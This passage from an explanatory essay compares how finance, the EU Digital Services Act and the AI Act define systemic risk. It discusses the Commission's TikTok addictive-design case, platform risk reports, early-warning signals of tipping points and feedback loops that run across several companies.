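Someone has to carry out the duties a law creates, but it is hard to decide who when a feedback loop runs through several companies and none of them intends the result. Financial regulation, the European Union's rules for online platforms and its rules for AI all use the term "systemic risk", but it has a different meaning in each, and the duties fall on different parties.

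### Three legal meanings

In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. The EU law that created the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 uses a similar definition. Neither definition requires anyone to be at fault. If many prudent banks sell the same investments because their risk models give similar results, that counts as systemic risk even though no bank has broken a rule. The Board monitors the EU's whole financial system but can only issue warnings and recommendations.

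The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) starts with a company. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess any systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act does not define "systemic", but it lists four groups of risk:

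- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", the kind of model behind chatbots. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society, and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

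| | Finance | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | AI Act, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Any part of the financial system | One large online service | The most capable general-purpose models |
| Who must act | Supervisors, central banks and financial firms | The platform or search engine | The company that provides the model |
| Harm that arises between companies | Covered if it threatens the financial system | Covered as far as one service contributes | Covered as far as one model contributes |

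The AI Act's preamble mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city, but the Act's definition of systemic risk would probably miss the slow loss of variety when AI companies train on each other's text, because that loss comes from the amount of machine-written text on the web, much of which less capable models could have produced. The definition would also miss a crash caused by many small, similar trading programs, which the financial definition covers.

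The laws also use different criteria for whom to watch. The DSA uses the number of users and the AI Act uses the number of calculations, both measures of size. Since 2011, international bank supervisors have scored the largest banks on size, complexity, activity abroad, links to other institutions and how hard the bank would be to replace. Banks with high scores must hold more capital. Links are closer than size to what drives a cascade, but none of these criteria measures a feedback loop's gain.

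Finance also has a rule that acts directly on a feedback loop, the countercyclical capital buffer. In a boom, rising prices let people borrow more, and the borrowing pushes prices up further. Authorities make banks hold more capital in good times and lower the requirement in bad times so that banks can keep lending. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020. The nearest equivalent in the DSA is Article 36, which lets the European Commission require special measures from large platforms, but only once a crisis threatens public security or health.

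### The case against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has applied it to feedback loops in a case against TikTok, a video service with 170 million EU users according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The Commission opened the case in February 2024 and has since published several sets of preliminary findings, which are accusations that TikTok can answer before any final decision.

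The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission alleges a habit-forming loop in which scrolling constantly rewards users with new videos, strengthening their urge to scroll until they are on "autopilot". It also accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

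The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. It suggested gradually disabling infinite scroll, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes TikTok's reply that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

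On 6 November the European Commission added the "rabbit hole" effect, in which TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of a type of video the more someone interacts with it. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this can harm people, especially children and vulnerable adults, when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. A teenager who lingers on weight-loss videos because they upset her will get more of them, since the system treats her viewing as interest.

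*TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, from the Society for Computers & Law, explains why the Commission judged these safeguards ineffective too. Similar videos still appeared too often despite TikTok's efforts to vary the feed. Pressing "not interested" might not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

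Dropping viewing time looks like the most promising of these changes because it weakens the loop without asking users to do anything, though likes would still feed into it. Optional controls tend to go unused. The DSA already requires large platforms to offer a feed that is not personalised, but Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reports a Commission official's estimate, given to Politico, that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose it. Among 170 million people, that would be about 340,000.

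The experiments that found little political effect from slanted video recommendations do not settle this case, because they did not study eating disorders or people who were already unwell. A ruling against TikTok would not show how strong the loop is. TikTok is accused of failing to assess and reduce a risk adequately, and the Commission can establish that without measuring how many people the feed has harmed.

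The DSA covers cases like a teenager's feed filling with weight-loss videos because many people could have the same experience separately. Such cases are also not systemic risk in the narrower sense defined at the start, since one teenager's feed can fill with these videos without affecting anyone else's.

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). If the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. News reports differ on whether this means TikTok's turnover or that of its parent company, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion if ByteDance's turnover is used.

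By late November the Commission had accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules but had not fined it, according to Infobae. One of these cases, on advertising, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from the company, so this one could also end in a settlement. American states have used the courts instead. In August 2026, Facebook's owner Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle most states' claims that it had designed addictive features and concealed research on the harm, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. A settlement that large gives other companies a reason to change their designs, but it came years after the alleged harm began.

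### What platforms say about their own risks

Under the DSA, platforms do most of the measuring themselves, assessing their own services every year and paying for independent audits. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, summarised the results for 23 platforms and two search engines in its second annual report on systemic risks, adopted on 1 July. The report emphasises dangers to children, including compulsive use, grooming and sexual images made with AI. It says recommenders built to maximise engagement could create feedback loops that repeatedly expose people to unrealistic beauty standards, and may encourage addiction-like behaviour even when no individual video is harmful.

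Some companies describe such loops openly. The report quotes the clothes retailer Zalando as saying that its recommendations become more accurate with use, and that this can repeatedly expose users to particular beauty standards. TikTok's 2025 assessment listed as a risk "Concentrated Content", which may be fine occasionally but harmful if someone sees it repeatedly. The Commission later accused TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly.

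The Board's report does not measure these loops. It describes possible harms but not how much harm has occurred, and it does not rank its examples by importance. It also does not call any safeguard a "best practice", and warns that many platforms may adopt a measure because it is cheap. This caution is sensible while the law is so new, but it means readers cannot tell whether a loop became stronger or weaker during the year.

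The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) described the first round of assessments, which 19 services published in late 2024, as an important step towards transparency. But according to Euronews (2025), civil society organisations complained that many of the reports concentrated on removing bad content and neglected design, particularly recommender systems. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress a year later in how platforms dealt with risks to elections and public debate.

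Outsiders cannot easily check the platforms' claims. EPD, a democracy group, says that platforms have not released the indicators needed to judge whether their measures work. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) describes the reports as so long, legalistic and hard to understand that its publisher built an AI tool to search them. The DSA lets approved researchers request internal data. *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, says that national authorities had received 77 applications by July.

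Some organisations have asked platforms to publish the results of A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a feature. This would be an improvement, because a company can hardly measure its own feedback loop well without such tests. Tests on scattered users can miss much of a ranking's effect, so regulators would also need results from tests on whole regions or countries.

### Signs that a tipping point is near

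Ideally, a regulator would detect a dangerous loop before it did damage. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that systems as different as lakes, climates and financial markets may show similar signs as they approach a tipping point. Near that point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, they vary more, and each measurement becomes more like the one before.

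The formula for the recommended song explains why these signs go together. Suppose random events also raise or lower the number of plays each week, by an amount e with variance σ²:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + s + e(t)

Disturbances fade more slowly as the gain g approaches 1, so the effects of old ones accumulate and raise the variance of weekly plays to σ²/(1−g²). Increasing g from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the variance from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². The correlation between one week's plays and the next week's equals g.

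These warning signs have appeared in at least one large experiment. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to an American lake and monitored a similar lake nearby. The signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) studied three American and two European share indices and found no evidence that the markets recovered more slowly from disturbances before major crashes. Variability did rise beforehand, but they cautioned that rising variability could also give false alarms. They suggested that increasingly strong shocks might have caused the crashes while the markets were still far from a tipping point.

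Studying only systems that collapsed can also make warning signals look more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected those that collapsed by chance. These often showed apparent warning signals, because a run of chance shocks that causes a collapse looks much like a gradual loss of stability. A fair test of the signals must therefore include systems that survived.

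Some tipping points give no warning of this kind. In the online forum, the 300 occasional members return only if at least 400 people came the evening before. With 101 regulars, attendance is 401. If one regular misses an evening, attendance drops to 400 and is back to 401 the next day. The forum recovers as fast as it ever did, yet it would collapse if two regulars missed the same evening. An overloaded computing service may behave similarly, clearing small bursts of traffic without trouble until a larger one leaves it stuck in overload.

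False alarms would be a serious problem even for a good test. Suppose a regulator checks 100 systems every month, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. That produces about 120 false alarms in ten years. If only one system approaches collapse in that time, more than 99% of the alarms will be false. The regulator could still use an alarm to justify a closer look, but not to justify shutting the system down.

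How often and how long a regulator must collect data also depends on the speed of the loop. Distinguishing a gain of 0.8 from one of 0.9 takes roughly 400 readings from each period, spaced about one trip round the loop apart. For each period, that is less than seven minutes of data for a computing service that retries every second, but nearly eight years for a loop that takes a week, by which time the company will have changed its algorithm many times. A regulator would also need records of outside events, since a month of unusual news can raise both variance and correlation without any change in the gain.

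A stress test avoids some of these problems by estimating how large a shock the system can survive. Bank supervisors calculate the effects of hypothetical recessions, and regulators could ask platforms and cloud companies for similar calculations. Tests on live systems would be more realistic but riskier, as Twitter's load test showed.

### Loops that cross company boundaries

A regulator with excellent data from one company could still miss a feedback loop that passes through several. In a bank run fed by social media, the platform can count how many people see an alarming message and the bank can observe some of the resulting withdrawals, but neither can calculate the loop's gain alone. Legal responsibility is also divided, since the platform is responsible for its feed under the DSA and the bank for its cash under banking law.

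Another gap is that the DSA's duties for large platforms generally do not cover private messages. Such rules would not have covered the rumours about Silicon Valley Bank in WhatsApp groups, and WhatsApp introduced its limits on forwarding voluntarily.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee the technology companies that banks depend on. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 critical providers, including Amazon's cloud business. The act is a useful precedent because it extends oversight from one industry to another that it depends on. But it protects only financial firms, so it doesn't cover a messaging service that fails in the same outage.

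AI has no comparable arrangement. Providers of the most capable models must assess their own models. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, but a provider cannot easily see how far its competitors' models share its errors. Meng and Chen's estimate for financial markets depends on how far models share errors.

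The Flash Crash was over within an hour, but investigators took almost five months to publish their joint findings. At the time, each exchange could see its own part of a cascade, but nobody could see the whole nearly as clearly. The crash led the SEC to address this problem in 2012 by ordering exchanges to build a shared database that would track orders across the American share and options markets.

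A similar database for posts and bank withdrawals would be dangerous if it identified people, because a government could use it to watch its citizens. Anonymous totals for each minute would be enough to estimate roughly how strongly alarm and withdrawals drive each other. Platforms and banks already hold most of the necessary records, but no public body in the EU or the United States appears to be responsible for combining them.
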